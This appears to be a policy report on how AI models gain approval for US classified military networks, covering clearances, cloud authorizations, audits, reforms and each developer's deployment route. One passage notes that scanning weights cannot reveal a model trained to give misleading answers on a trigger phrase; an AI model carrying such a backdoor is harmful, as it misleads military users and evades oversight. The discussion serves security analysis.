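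Carroll found no official figures on how long authorizations take. The closest is a cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 of its own projects, which found that they took up to 36 months. Because that sample is small and the rest of the evidence is mostly practitioners' accounts, the evidence is more useful for explaining delays than for measuring them.

Officials also have little reason to hurry. They are held responsible for breaches but not for delays. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule. The Pentagon separated these jobs so that deadlines would not override security. Carroll thinks the result is delay without much security, because few assessors understand the technology, the threats and the mission together.

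One remedy is for officials to accept each other's work, which the government calls reciprocity. The Department of Defense's *Resolving Risk Management Framework and Cybersecurity Reciprocity Issues* (2024), a memorandum from the deputy secretary, called for more of it. Carroll finds that reciprocity still falls short and proposes that one valid authorization should by default let the whole military use a system, with exceptions such as nuclear command and control. She would also have continuous automated attacks test the system for weaknesses. Her plan makes good sense for firewalls and login systems, but it is riskier for a language model, because a model that summarizes supply reports well may be poor at intelligence analysis, and a security test would not reveal that.

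### What the 2025 construct changes

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which it presented as a replacement for "static checklists and manual processes". The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, including automation, reciprocity, inheritance of shared services and a focus on the controls that matter most.

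The old steps remain. The DoD CIO's chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, assigns the first three to the design phase and one of the remaining four to each later phase. Most of the change comes after approval. In the operations phase, systems feed data to automated dashboards, and a watch officer can disconnect any system that becomes too risky. High-risk systems also undergo penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. If monitoring works well enough, a system can hold a continuous authorization instead of going through periodic reviews.

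The change is incomplete. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has since said the department is "already moving out on" the overhaul of the framework and the authorization process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. A developer entering now will probably go through the familiar steps, with more automated reporting. The dashboards would alert the Pentagon to a break-in, but they might not show that the model had started giving worse answers.

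### Intelligence systems and secure rooms

If a system on a military network holds sensitive compartmented information, a Pentagon official cannot authorize it alone. The system also needs an authorization from the intelligence community. The chief information officer of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence delegates the power to grant that authorization to individual agencies. A few military officials hold both kinds of authority. Carroll expects more systems to need both approvals as commanders add more raw intelligence to them, because agencies usually treat raw intelligence as compartmented.

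Two directives from the Director of National Intelligence set the basic rules. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, from 2008, covers computer systems. It makes the head of each agency responsible for accepting risk, allows the appointment of authorizing officials and encourages agencies to reuse each other's assessments. It relies on the same NIST approach as the Pentagon, so a developer's technical evidence may serve both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, though each still signs its own authorization.

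ICD 705, from 2010, covers SCIFs, the secure rooms for compartmented information. Its technical standards deal with walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing and electronic signals that might leak. An agency should accept a room that another agency has accredited, unless the room needed a waiver. The rule applies to data centers as well as analysts' offices. If an AI model processes compartmented reports, its servers must be inside an accredited space, and an engineer must be inside one to look at a failed response.

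Companies can read both directives, but the details of a particular approval are harder to get. An outside program manager may not have access to the secure networks where intelligence agencies list their officials and manage authorizations.

### Entering through a host

Developers can avoid much of this work through inheritance. A system that runs on an approved cloud inherits controls the cloud already meets, such as guarded buildings, firewalls and identity checks. A platform on top of the cloud can add more, including logging and software patching. Carroll reports that shared services can satisfy more than 80% of the required controls for applications designed to run inside one of these platforms. On a system with 400 controls, that would leave fewer than 80 for the program itself.

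That figure is for software applications in general and may not carry over to a large model with unusual chips and storage needs. But the principle explains how a developer with no accredited cloud could reach classified networks early. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Claude reached them through a 2024 arrangement in which Palantir supplied the software platform and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud. The hosts went through the infrastructure approvals, and Anthropic supplied the model.

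Inheritance shortens a military customer's own authorization but does not replace it. AWS describes its provisional authorization as reusable evidence that reduces the time the customer needs to authorize its system. The customer still has to decide who may use the model, which documents the model can reach, how long to keep prompts and what users may do with the answers.

This gives hosts considerable influence over which models the government can use. A host can add a new developer's model to a platform that officials already trust, while a developer without a host would have to build and accredit its own platform. According to Carroll, operators of shared platforms tend to put established programs with stable funding first, which disadvantages newcomers. And because many systems inherit the same controls, a flaw in the host can affect all of them.

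### From the developer's servers to a Secret network

Suppose the developer of the Army logistics unit's model has no classified cloud and licenses the model to a host that has an IL6 authorization.

The developer trains the model on its own unclassified computers and gives the host a copy of the weights. Someone then has to move the file onto the air-gapped Secret network, usually on physical media or through a cross-domain solution, a guarded connection that inspects what passes between networks. Staff can scan the file for malware and compare its digital fingerprint with that of the developer's copy to confirm that nobody altered it on the way.

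Some model file formats can carry hidden programs, which a malware scanner may catch. But the weights are numbers, and the scanner cannot tell whether training has taught the model to give misleading answers when a prompt contains a particular phrase. A matching fingerprint won't reveal that flaw either if it was there when the file left the developer.

When the cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate a new version of Claude, they give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its responses with reference results and human answers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests and only responds to feedback and requests. The court does not give the pass marks, and realistic prompts could still miss a flaw that appears only in rare conditions.

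The host next connects the model to the unit's documents, but does not have to train the model on them. German describes a common design, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the secret documents stay in a separate library. When a planner asks a question, the software searches only the part of the library that the planner is allowed to see, passes the relevant passages to the model and returns its answer. Many systems then erase the exchange. Enforcement of the need-to-know rule therefore depends on the search software, and the model does not retain the secrets.

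Training a model on the documents would be more dangerous. German's sources, some of whom sell retrieval systems and so have a commercial interest in the point, warn that a model trained on all of an agency's files could reveal them to anyone who asked the right question. The government would probably have to treat such a model's weights as classified, and the host could no longer offer the same copy to users with different access.

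Once the tests are complete, the unit's authorizing official reviews the evidence for the whole system, including what it inherits from the host, and signs the authorization to operate. The official may require extra controls or limit the use. Approval can be slow even for unclassified work. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's approved tools for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing.

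When the developer releases a better model, the transfer, scanning and testing start again. The unit may also have to rewrite its instructions, because a prompt that worked with one version can fail with the next. Security precautions are one reason a classified network can run an older model than the public uses.

### Which rules apply to the model itself

Most of the approvals deal with a model's surroundings. FedRAMP and DISA assess the cloud, ICD 705 covers the room, and nearly all the NIST controls cover accounts, networks, records and equipment. These controls can stop an outsider from stealing or changing the model's weights, but they do little about a model that is inaccurate.

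The evaluations before deployment are the main check on the model's behavior, and in September 2026 the Pentagon set firmer written requirements for them. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a new instruction that makes the department's component organizations responsible for every AI capability they use. Each component must assess the risks of each specific use, confirm before deployment that performance benchmarks and risk reduction are sufficient, and keep monitoring the benchmarks during operation. The instruction also calls for tools that detect unintended bias.

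The instruction also protects government data and controls the use of AI in programming. Contracts for approved tools that help write the department's software should guarantee that nobody uses government data or prompts to train outside models. Staff may not put non-public code or technical documents into unapproved AI services. A human must approve AI-written changes to functions that are critical to safety or security, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Those records would help investigators trace a fault to a coding assistant, but the requirement doesn't make the assistant's developer disclose its training data.

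The June 2026 memorandum's rule against modifying a fielded system without approval also covers the model. The rule matters mainly for models on connected government clouds, since a developer cannot reach a model on an air-gapped network.

The September instruction is the closest of these rules to a performance standard, but it lets each component decide which benchmarks to use and what score is sufficient. A model could meet an Army logistics unit's requirements and fail a Navy logistics unit's stricter ones, and neither result would affect the host's FedRAMP certification or impact level.

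## What audits, official counts and investigations show

Companies complain that the approvals take too long, while some auditors, journalists and security officials say they miss too many problems. Official evidence supports both complaints, though most of it concerns defense contractors and cloud providers in general, not AI developers.

Two studies cover facility clearances in the most depth. *Industrial Security* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is an 18-month audit of DCSA. The auditors examined the agency's records and held 12 focus groups with 80 of its regional staff, about a quarter of that workforce. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) looks at the process from the companies' side. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, interviewed and surveyed companies between July and November 2025, with funding from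 the Pentagon office in charge of industrial security policy.

Only 105 of the 6,734 companies MITRE cites took part in its study. The other 6,629 are companies that some of the participants represent or advise. Only five participants were "nontraditional" contractors, the category closest to a young AI company with no Pentagon work. MITRE had trouble recruiting them because many weren't seeking defense contracts and saw no benefit in taking part. The study therefore helps explain what goes wrong for companies that deal with the Pentagon, but it can't show how many others stay away. GAO also didn't count companies that never applied.

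### How long a facility clearance takes

DCSA publishes no average time for granting a facility clearance. It tells applicants there are too many variables to give a timeline, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide by Jones on a recruitment site for cleared workers. The agency's budget documents show that it issued 1,132 clearances in fiscal year 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 482 in an earlier count. The drop is encouraging, but it doesn't show how long a typical company waits.

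Much of the delay comes from sending paperwork back and forth. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. Common faults include vague answers about foreign contracts and lists of managers that contradict the company's own governance documents. Some applicants send a chart of their employees when DCSA wants a chart of their owners. Government officials told MITRE that more than half of first submissions had errors or gaps. The companies didn't dispute this, but said DCSA points out errors a few at a time, so correcting one leads to a request to correct another.

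Foreign investment adds time. MITRE found that reviewing a company's foreign ownership and agreeing on a remedy commonly takes 40 weeks or more, and final approval of some agreements takes years. That estimate rests on companies' accounts and cannot be checked against an official figure, because DCSA reports no start-to-finish measure for these cases, according to Jones in *FOCI and the SF-328*.

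The company's senior managers also need personal clearances. ClearanceJobs reports that Top Secret clearances now take an average of 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. For Secret clearances, the investigation averages 59 days and the decision 117. These averages can't be compared with older published figures, which often covered only the fastest 90% of cases. GAO found that agencies had missed their time goals for nearly every phase of the personal clearance process. In another review, it recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence start checking whether agencies' clearance data is reliable. The 18 months that Anthropic's vetting took may therefore be fairly ordinary, but nobody has published enough cases to be sure.

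### Why new companies get stuck

The wait for a clearance begins only once a company has a sponsor, and for many newcomers finding one is the harder problem. The usual proof that a company needs classified access is the DD-254, a government form that sets out a contract's security requirements. The rules let agencies issue it while still seeking bids, but companies of all sizes told MITRE that agencies rarely do so before awarding the contract. This makes it hard for a company without a clearance to win the contract that would justify one.

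Six interviewees said that government contracting staff were unwilling to sponsor companies or didn't know how. Sponsorship then falls to large contractors, which understand the process better and can coach a newcomer through it, but have an incentive to choose subcontractors that are already cleared. Smaller companies also told MITRE that working under a large contractor cut their profit margins and could expose their intellectual property. An AI developer might reasonably hesitate to reveal its technology to a sponsor that sells competing AI products.

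Some delays come from confusion over terms. One company already had a favorable finding from an intelligence agency when a military department asked for its "facility clearance". The company didn't realize this was another name for what it held, so it went through the whole process again.

Companies also described DCSA offices applying the same rules differently. Some offices demanded a new accreditation when a contractor upgraded an operating system, while others accepted the results of a security scan. Some reviewed the use of an accredited classified cloud again for each contract. An office that treated every update as a new system could hurt AI developers more than most contractors, because they release new models several times a year.

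MITRE lists 74 problems and 155 recommended actions, and it attributes most of the problems to how officials carry out the rules, rarely to the law itself. It recommends that agencies issue the DD-254 no later than the request for bids and sponsor more small companies themselves. It also recommends using software to check applications for errors, letting contractors with superior security ratings certify additional sites for interim approval, and renaming the "facility clearance" an "entity clearance" so that newcomers stop assuming they must first build a secure building.

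One of MITRE's proposals would make entry harder by requiring every cleared company to have a fourth manager, responsible for the security of its information systems. MITRE estimates a full-time salary of about $119,000 to $164,000, though a small company could fill the job part-time. None of the three managers now required needs cybersecurity expertise, which is odd for companies that mainly sell software.

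### Too few inspections

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and about 5,500 classified computer systems that contractors run. Pentagon guidance generally calls for a security review of each facility every 12 or 18 months. GAO compared the agency's resources with the reviews it completed:

| Fiscal year | Spending on industrial security | Field staff | Reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|
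| 2021 | $109.4 million | 319 | 49 |
| 2022 | $103.7 million | 310 | 2,775 |
| 2023 | $102.8 million | 294 | 3,618 |
| 2024 | $139.0 million | 293 | 4,692 |
| 2025 | $163.2 million | 329 | 4,634 |

The pandemic explains the low counts in the first two years, when DCSA monitored many companies remotely instead. But in 2023 it still completed about a third of the 9,611 reviews due. By 2025 it reached roughly 49% of the facilities due for an annual assessment, according to Jones, who cites its budget documents. Spending rose 17% between 2024 and 2025, yet the number of reviews fell slightly. Part of the money went to a new computer system, and 42 of the 76 additional staff went to headquarters, partly to vet companies' foreign ownership under the law Congress passed in 2019.

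DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. The agency wants more staff, so it benefits from a high figure. But DCSA tries to inspect the riskiest sites first, which should leave safer ones waiting, so the effect of delay could be even larger than the figure suggests.

In 2023 DCSA asked the Pentagon for 436 more inspectors, system specialists and supervisors over several years, which would have more than doubled its field staff. The Pentagon office that oversees DCSA had not acted on the request by September 2025. Officials there said the proposal lacked data and wasn't clearly tied to policy requirements. They were considering fewer mandatory reviews or a larger role for the military departments.

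The problem is sharper for companies that hold no classified material on their own premises, which may include an AI developer whose engineers work only at a host's site. A single national center oversees about 5,000 such facilities, 40% of the total. In June 2025 it had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. All 12 focus groups of DCSA regional employees criticized the center, mainly for thin staffing and slow responses to industry. Some of these employees may resent a center that took over part of their work, but its leaders also said that they were understaffed. The center conducted about 100 remote reviews in fiscal 2025, and the plan for 2026 was 800 to 1,200, with eight employees on loan from the regions to help.

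The reviews find mostly procedural problems. In September 2025 DCSA listed 1,032 open vulnerabilities. The largest categories were faulty procedures, missing training and poor control of who may see classified information. About 11% concerned computer systems. DCSA also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in the year, most of them reported by the contractors themselves. Typically, classified information had ended up on an unclassified system.

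According to Jones, over 99% of the companies that DCSA rated in fiscal 2025 were satisfactory or better, and the agency invalidated 24 clearances and revoked none. This could mean that cleared companies are careful, or that reviews rarely uncover serious failures. We can't tell which while about half of the facilities due for assessment don't get one.

GAO recommended better tools for regional staff to spot trends, a formal Pentagon plan to address the staff shortage, a full assessment of the national center, and consultation with users while DCSA replaces its main database. The Pentagon agreed with all of these recommendations. GAO did not insist on more inspectors, and the Pentagon could also openly decide to accept fewer reviews, which would at least make someone responsible for the risk.

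### Costs and flaws in cloud approvals

In January 2024, a separate GAO audit found that providers' and agencies' estimates of the cost of a FedRAMP authorization ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. They had counted different things, partly because the White House budget office had not told agencies which costs to track. FedRAMP's figure of under 30 days for a final review leaves out the months a provider spends preparing, so it shows that final reviews have become faster but reveals little about the total time.

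In 2023 the Pentagon's inspector general audited military systems that ran on authorized commercial clouds. The military services had chosen clouds with the right approvals. Reusing an earlier security assessment saves authorizing officials from repeating it, but some had not read all the documents that described the remaining risks.

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed the best-known failure in July 2025, when it reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon. The systems held sensitive unclassified data at IL4 and IL5. Because foreigners could not work on them directly, Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. An engineer would describe the fix and send the commands, and the escort would paste them in. Many escorts knew much less about the software than the engineers they supervised, and might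 not have recognized a malicious command.

Microsoft replied that the arrangement followed government requirements, that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had other controls, including an internal review of requests. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud support. Hegseth ordered a review, and in August he announced a formal letter of concern to the company and an outside audit of the program. In September the Pentagon rewrote its cloud requirements to bar vendors from using staff in adversary countries, and it required escorts to have relevant technical skills.

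ProPublica exposed a weakness in the approval process but did not report that anyone had used the arrangement to spy. It later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the Pentagon in early 2025. The plan mentioned escorted access but did not say that the engineers were in China or even that they were foreign. A former Pentagon chief information officer told the reporters he had not known about the practice. The approvals had covered the escorts' citizenship and clearances, but not whether they could understand the work.

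In March 2026 ProPublica reported on a second case, Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud for sensitive unclassified government work. FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking for proper documentation, including an explanation of how the service encrypted data moving between servers. In 2024 they wrote that they lacked confidence that they could judge its overall security. FedRAMP authorized it anyway at the end of that year, largely because agencies and contractors were already using it widely. Refusing approval would have disrupted many customers, so FedRAMP had already lost much of its leverage. Microsoft stood by the service's security.

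Both cases matter to an AI developer that relies on another company's cloud. A maintenance engineer with enough access to the cloud might be able to copy a model's weights or read users' prompts, and the developer would have little way to find out. The Pentagon's ban on engineers in China does not address assessors' dependence on what the provider chooses to write down.

### Attempts to speed up approval

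The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched its Bridge Program in August 2026 to remove obstacles that keep successful prototypes from wider military use. DIU's director, Owen West, named classified facilities, cybersecurity accreditation and testing as the program's three areas of work, according to MeriTalk. On its *Bridge Program* page, DIU promises to halve the time for cyber authorizations and to open shared classified sites around the country.

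DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026) describes a Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) plan to sponsor startups for clearances through small prototype contracts in a chosen field of technology. In return for information such as a product roadmap, DIU would take a company through the clearance process and hold its clearance for a fixed period, probably more than a year. The company could then join classified discussions about what the military needs before it won a major contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would still decide whether each company qualified.

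Blake Moore, DCSA's chief operating officer, said in September 2026 that a fast-track process for startups was already cutting clearance times by a factor of five to six. The agency now runs steps in parallel that it used to run one after another, and it uses AI to sort cases. A reduction that large would shorten a vetting as long as Anthropic's to three or four months. But Moore did not say how long clearances took before the change or how many companies had used the process, and DCSA may have chosen easier cases than average. DIU had not yet published its first request for applicants, so the Bridge Program itself had no results.

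The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has a project called TurboFCL that uses language models to guide companies through the application, fill in forms and catch mistakes. Two companies were due to deliver prototypes in December 2025, with a trial in 2026. DARPA has invited applicants and sponsoring agencies to try the software and complete a survey. If it works, the share of packages that DCSA returns should fall below the 67% the agency reported. No trial results appear to be public yet.

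A third obstacle is the lack of places to do classified work. The Secure Space Network addresses this with about 50 mobile secure rooms. The rooms will go to sites including military bases and centers that advise businesses on government contracts, according to Burkhart and colleagues. People MITRE interviewed had asked for something similar, because small companies sometimes travel long distances just to read a classified request for bids.

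DCSA (2026) set the most ambitious target in a plan published in June. It wants to finish vetting 90% of facility clearance and foreign ownership cases within 14 days of receiving a package, and the rest within 30. Companies would then put any remedy for foreign ownership in place within an average of 45 days. The vetting target excludes the time before DCSA receives a package, so the agency could meet it without shortening the search for a sponsor. The target may also exclude the weeks a company spends correcting a rejected application. The plan depends on a new database that DCSA promises by the end of fiscal 2027, but officials told GAO that its last part would arrive in fiscal 2028.

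### Whether faster approval means weaker approval

Reformers argue that delay itself endangers national security. West wrote that too much promising technology dies in an "endless clearance, authorization, budgeting cycle", DefenseScoop reported. Prescott Paulin, a Pentagon official who works with industry, said, "You know who doesn't care about compliance? Our adversaries." According to a ClearanceJobs commentary on the MITRE study, established contractors sometimes do work meant for uncleared specialists because the specialists can't get approval in time. If so, a strict process can leave the military with a weaker supplier. The commentary gives no estimate of how often this happens.

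Foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from US companies thousands of times a year. In a 2024 overview of the program, DCSA warned that its shortage of staff and technological tools gives adversaries opportunities to operate undetected at cleared sites, and it called the ratio of field staff to facilities and systems "untenable". For security officials, each newly cleared company is another place to inspect when the agency is already behind.

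Some reforms would improve both speed and security. When a company reports a change of ownership or management in DCSA's database, the system blocks further reports until the agency has dealt with the first, which can take more than a year. Some companies told MITRE that they hold back reports until they have several to send together. These delays mean that DCSA learns late about the foreign investors it is supposed to watch. Fixing the database, checking forms automatically and running steps in parallel would reduce delays while keeping every check.

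Faster entry conflicts with regular inspection mainly because staff are limited. Companies that enter through the Bridge Program will need inspections for as long as they stay cleared, and the proposed rule on foreign ownership could add tens of thousands of uncleared suppliers to DCSA's workload. Without more inspectors, faster entry would probably mean longer gaps between reviews. DCSA's June plan sets deadlines for vetting new companies but none for clearing the inspection backlog. It also tells staff to "act like a services business, not a monopoly utility" and to measure customer satisfaction. That may make the agency more helpful to newcomers, but it also gives inspectors a reason to go easy on the companies they inspect.

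Speed and strictness also conflict when a check requires expert judgment. Software can spot a missing signature in seconds, but reporters had to find out who was typing commands into the Pentagon's cloud, and FedRAMP's reviewers asked for years without getting a full account of Microsoft's encryption. An official with a 14-day deadline would have to approve such a case with questions still open or send it back. The GCC High decision suggests that approval is more likely when the product is already widely used.

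## How each developer's models reached classified networks

Five American developers feature most prominently in the public record of AI on classified networks: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Reflection. That record comes mostly from company announcements, officials' remarks to reporters, a court order and some heavily redacted contracts. It contains fairly good evidence of when agreements were made and authorizations granted, but much less evidence of which models people then used.

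### OpenAI

OpenAI's technology reached classified networks first, inside a Microsoft product. In May 2024 Microsoft deployed a language model for US intelligence agencies on a system with no internet connection. A senior Microsoft executive called it the first major model to run that way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Creates Top Secret Generative AI Service for US Spies* (2024). Gizmodo's *Microsoft Has a New Offline AI Service Designed for U.S. Spies* (2024) reported that the model was based on OpenAI's GPT-4.

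Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, was installed before it had full approval. Microsoft (2025) announced in January 2025 that its Top Secret cloud was authorized to offer the service under ICD 503, the intelligence directive on computer systems. In February DISA authorized the service for Secret data at IL6, according to Microsoft (2025). The service had reached FedRAMP High the previous September, so Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) described it as approved at every level of government classification. DefenseScoop reported that customers of the Top Secret cloud could use GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

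OpenAI's direct dealings with the Pentagon started later. Until 2024 its terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In the summer of 2025 the company won a two-year prototype contract worth up to $200 million. It signed a modification on February 6, 2026, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). On February 27, it agreed to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the deal that night, hours after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

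An amendment of the same date provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff and help them use its models. Some may go to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. For a contract like this, OpenAI probably needs a facility clearance, which a developer that only licenses its model to a host can avoid.

It can be unclear which version of a contract was signed. A government lawyer confirmed to Biddle's outlet that one released version of OpenAI's contract was final, then told the outlet within hours to disregard that answer. OpenAI says that version was an early draft.

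### Anthropic

Anthropic's models reached the military's classified networks through other companies' systems, under a 2024 arrangement with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS). US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A Reuters story carried by WDEZ in March 2026 described Claude as the first AI model approved for classified military networks.

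Anthropic also obtained its own Top Secret facility clearance from DCSA after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. These cover only unclassified data, so they did not put Claude on any Secret network. In July Anthropic won its own two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August it agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

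The court order gives no date for the clearance, so agencies may have used Claude on classified networks while DCSA was still vetting Anthropic. The rules would have allowed that as long as Anthropic's staff saw nothing classified.

### Google, xAI and Reflection

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to build tools that could read classified data and make recommendations inside existing military platforms, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*. Google's offer included access to its own AI chips.

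Google can host its own models because it sells an air-gapped version of its cloud. It reached an agreement for classified work in the last days of April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees had written to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to refuse.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed in February to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems. It appears in later Pentagon announcements as SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, because the two merged early in 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained. Reflection, a startup that develops models with downloadable weights, won none of the 2025 awards. Its public route begins with the agreements of May 2026.

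| Developer | Host | Dates and levels | Contract value | Evidence of classified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | FedRAMP High, September 2024; Top Secret, January 2025; IL6, February 2025 | Not published | Microsoft installed a model for intelligence agencies in May 2024 |
| OpenAI, directly | Palantir's Maven platform, for some users | Agreement for classified networks, February 2026; IL5, August 2026 | Up to $200 million | Maven users had it by September 2026 |
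| Anthropic | Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud | Classified networks, 2024; FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, June 2025 | Up to $200 million | Agencies used it from 2024; the Pentagon began removing it in 2026 |
| Google | Its own cloud | IL5, December 2025; agreement for classified networks, April 2026 | Up to $200 million | The Pentagon was testing it in June 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Palantir's Maven platform, for some users | Agreement for classified networks, February 2026; IL5, August 2026 | Up to $200 million | Maven users had it by September 2026 |
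| Reflection | Not announced | Agreement for IL6 and IL7, May 2026 | Not published | Agreement only |

The $200 million figures are ceilings on the 2025 prototype contracts. They don't show what the Pentagon has paid or how much of the money relates to classified work.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS would deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. It added Oracle later that day, Federal News Network reported. Emil Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had signed up open-source developers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

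The eight companies do different jobs, and most of them need at least one of the others.

| Company | What it mainly brings | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A cloud with Secret and Top Secret authorizations | Leading models, such as OpenAI's |
| AWS | A cloud that already hosted Claude | Leading models |
| Oracle | A cloud | Leading models |
| Google | A cloud, the Gemini models and its own chips | Little |
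| OpenAI | Models | A host |
| SpaceX | xAI's Grok models | A host, at least for Maven |
| Reflection | Models with downloadable weights | A host |
| Nvidia | Chips, and some models of its own | Hosts to install the chips |

The table simplifies a little. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models, but on classified networks they have mattered mainly as hosts for other developers' models. Microsoft's cloud approvals are the best documented of the four cloud providers'. The Pentagon gave no details of Oracle's approvals in its announcement.

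Nvidia needs an agreement less than the others do, because most AI systems run on its chips whether or not the Pentagon deals with it directly. It is probably on the list more for its software and open models than for its chips. SiliconANGLE could not tell which products the contracts covered.

### Signed agreements and working systems

The May agreements do not show which models were already running on classified networks. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether all eight companies already had authorization or some were on expedited paths to it, but spokespeople did not answer.

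The companies were at different stages. OpenAI and SpaceX had already deployed tools for military scenarios, according to the Washington Examiner, and the May agreements extended them to everyday work. Google had signed days earlier. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude. The best evidence of use came in September, when Michael described what users of Maven, Palantir's system for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets, thought of ChatGPT and Grok. He did not say what they thought of Gemini.

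A model can also be authorized but little used. Microsoft's OpenAI service had been approved for Secret data for a year when Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February 2026 that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. Both statements may be true, because intelligence agencies could have been using OpenAI's models on their own networks, and a military unit cannot use an authorized service until it buys the service and its own official approves the system. German, however, described Claude more cautiously, as "among the only" models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks.

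### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff who use the department's AI use it through GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, which holds data up to IL5. The Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. Claude never joined, because the talks about adding it turned into the dispute over terms of use.

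ChatGPT and Grok joined the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026, nearly nine months after it launched (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker attributed part of the delay to security testing, which took months for ChatGPT. The Pentagon's version, ChatGPT Mil, handles document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It started with chat, file uploads, shared projects and custom assistants, and OpenAI plans to add more features. Grok is offered as Starshield AI, after SpaceX's brand for government customers.

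The user figures suggest that the average person used the platform lightly. By May, according to the Department of War, more than 1.3 million people had used it and sent "tens of millions" of prompts. If that means 20 to 90 million, the average user sent between 15 and 70 prompts in five months, or about three a week at most. The department also counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, but one official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents." The two may mean different things by the word, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat the department's count as a measure of sophisticated use.

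GenAI.mil gives little indication of what happens on classified networks. German noted in April that it could not search secret databases, unlike products from Palantir and others. Andrew Mapes plans to extend it to IL6 and IL7, which would change that and give cleared staff a choice of models in one place.

### Replacing Claude

When the dispute with Anthropic became public in February 2026, a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Another Axios report, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), quoted an official who said any break would need an "orderly replacement", and the break came less than two weeks later.

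By then Claude was part of military operations. US Central Command used it for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran even after Hegseth's ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other tools. Engineers were already working to put other models into government-controlled environments, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers*.

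Replacing Claude was hard because the military and its main vendors had already built it deeply into their systems, Vincent reported. In June the Pentagon was still testing possible replacements. An expert quoted in the Reuters story expected the change to cost a substantial amount, but the Pentagon has not published a figure.

Ten contractors backed by J2 Ventures, which invests in defense startups, also stopped using Claude for defense work and began replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

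On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Everything on Maven had moved months earlier, he said, and the rest would follow by the end of the month. President Trump had allowed six months from February 27, so the migration was slightly late but still quick for work that officials had called massively disruptive. Michael did not say whether his estimate counted systems, users or requests. If it counted requests, the remaining 10% could include many small systems that were the hardest to convert.

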